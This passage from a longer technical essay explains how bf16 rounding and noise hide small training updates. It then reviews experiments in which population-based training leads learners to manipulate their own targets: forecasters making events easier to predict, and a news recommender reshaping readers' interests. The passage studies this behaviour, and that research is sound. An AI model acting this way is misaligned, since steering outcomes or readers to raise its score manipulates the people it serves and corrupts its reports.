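An update can also be too small for the computer to store. Many developers run language models with weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than about 0.00003. With a learning rate of one millionth, nearly all updates to a weight near 0.01 are smaller than that.

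Most developers keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which the optimizer updates, and the model computes with a rounded version. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect of this rounding while training five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on maths problems by reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The small updates added up in the 32-bit copy until a weight crossed the boundary to the next bf16 value.

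*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared weights before and after entire training runs. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in bf16, while supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Many more weights had therefore changed by the end of a run than change in any one step.

With a 32-bit copy, rounding delays the push's effect but doesn't remove it. In the running example, the push alone would take thousands of updates to move a weight of 0.01 across a rounding boundary. Noise moves it across much sooner, and the push slightly changes how often it crosses upward. The rounded weight is never more than half the gap between adjacent rounded values from the 32-bit one, so the rounding error can't grow during training.

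In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that the model that generated the answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit copy. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights at a learning rate of one millionth, and only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step. On 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised an unrounded model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the rounded model stayed at 19% through three updates.

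A lag of 150 updates hardly matters for a push that needs 216,000 resolutions, but it could matter in a short run. If each update in FutureWorld used 32 questions, its eight days contained only about 80 updates. The forecasts still improved, so a lag of that kind evidently doesn't prevent all learning.

To remove the lag, Gao and Gao round each weight up or down at random, with odds set so that the rounded value equals the original weight on average. They then compute the training loss on the same rounded weights that produced the answers. In 25 matched comparisons, this method beat ordinary rounding by more than one point 18 times, came within a point of it six times and did worse once. The average gain was 6.1 points.

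Without a 32-bit copy, rounding is much more damaging because any update it discards is lost. At the usual settings, a single Adam step can't exceed about seven times the learning rate. With a learning rate of one millionth, a weight of 0.01 would therefore stay at 0.01, however long training continued and however consistent the push was.

Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured these losses in models that control robots. Nine of 12 public codebases had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 with no 32-bit copy. In Singh's runs with one such model, rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 96% to 99.95% at a tenth of that rate. The changes from weight decay were also too small to remain after rounding.

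The problem was hard to see in the training loss. For another robot model trained at a very low learning rate, the loss fell to 0.25 without a full-precision copy of the weights and to 0.19 with one, but the robot's task success rate was 5.1% without the copy and 80.9% with it. A developer who lowers the learning rate to average out the noise, but stores the weights only in bf16, may therefore erase the updates instead.

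Random rounding can also keep small updates from being lost when there is no 32-bit copy. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) explains that ordinary rounding can send the same small value to zero every time, while random rounding preserves it on average. An update of one millionth to a weight of 0.01 would usually do nothing, but about one time in 60 it would move the weight to the next representable value. A fine-tuning experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between 32-bit weights and bf16 weights with random rounding.

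These experiments all measured ordinary learning, not influence. Rounding acts on the whole update, so there is no reason to expect it to remove the part that came from influence and keep the part that came from accuracy. If rounding has erased a model's influence updates, it has probably erased most of its accuracy updates too.

### Slopes that change sign

People's reactions to forecasts can change. Traders might copy a system's forecasts for a year and then learn to bet against them, so a slope of 0.01 becomes −0.01. The forecast then moves from about 0.3 points above the honest value to about 0.3 points below it.

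Whether the forecast keeps up with changes in the slope depends on the step size. At a step size of 0.001, the accuracy term erases most of the effect of past pushes within about 500 resolutions. If the slope reverses every 5,000 resolutions, the average forecast reaches nearly the full offset in each direction. If it reverses every 100, the offset stays within about 0.03 points.

Persuasive wording is not forgotten in this way. Equal periods of positive and negative slope still cancel, but if the positive periods are longer, the difference accumulates. A habit the model learned while readers followed its forecasts would also remain after they stopped, because without a slope there is no push in either direction. Only chance, a penalty or some other training would change it.

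### A large incentive that plain training missed

Noise and rounding can hide a push that is present in the training formula. Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when the formula contains no push, using tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner makes a small error now by predicting more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

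Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The incentive wasn't small, so the result doesn't show that small incentives wash out. The gradient at each step contains only the slope of the current error with the current targets held fixed, so it has no term for how the second prediction changes the next target. Making the first number more variable would increase the benefit, but neither that nor more data would add the missing term. In the running example, detecting the push takes a large number of updates, but here no number would be enough.

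The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often began to sacrifice current accuracy for easier targets. The scoring formula hadn't changed, but selection compares the scores learners achieved, which include the benefit of having made the targets easier.

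In a second test, a reinforcement learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point on the next step. Training credited each move only with its immediate reward. With plain sampled-reward training, the learner learned to defect, as intended, but population-based training again often led to cooperation.

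When training on sampled rewards scores each forecast separately, a forecast gets credit for making its own event more certain but not for making a later question easier. A forecaster trained this way could therefore learn to influence the event it is forecasting and still have no training signal to influence later ones.

Even this separation isn't completely reliable. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a particular starting setup. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so a cooperative move usually followed another one and received the reward that the earlier move had earned. Similarly, if a forecaster keeps publishing similar forecasts, each one might get credit for the effects of earlier ones.

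Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the task so that each learner's successor benefits from its actions. In most cases, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training. With only 10 learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where recommendations changed readers' interests and how often they returned. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership faster. It changed the readership more than plain training did only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favor the extra advantage from changing the readership.

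Selection can reveal a missing incentive, but noise can still hide a small one. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a forecaster on separate sets of events, one publishing the honest 80% and the other 80.31%. Each version would need about 1.4 billion outcomes before the difference in their scores was as large as the random error in that difference. If one version's wording instead raised each event's probability from 80% to 80.1%, each version would need only about 320,000 outcomes.
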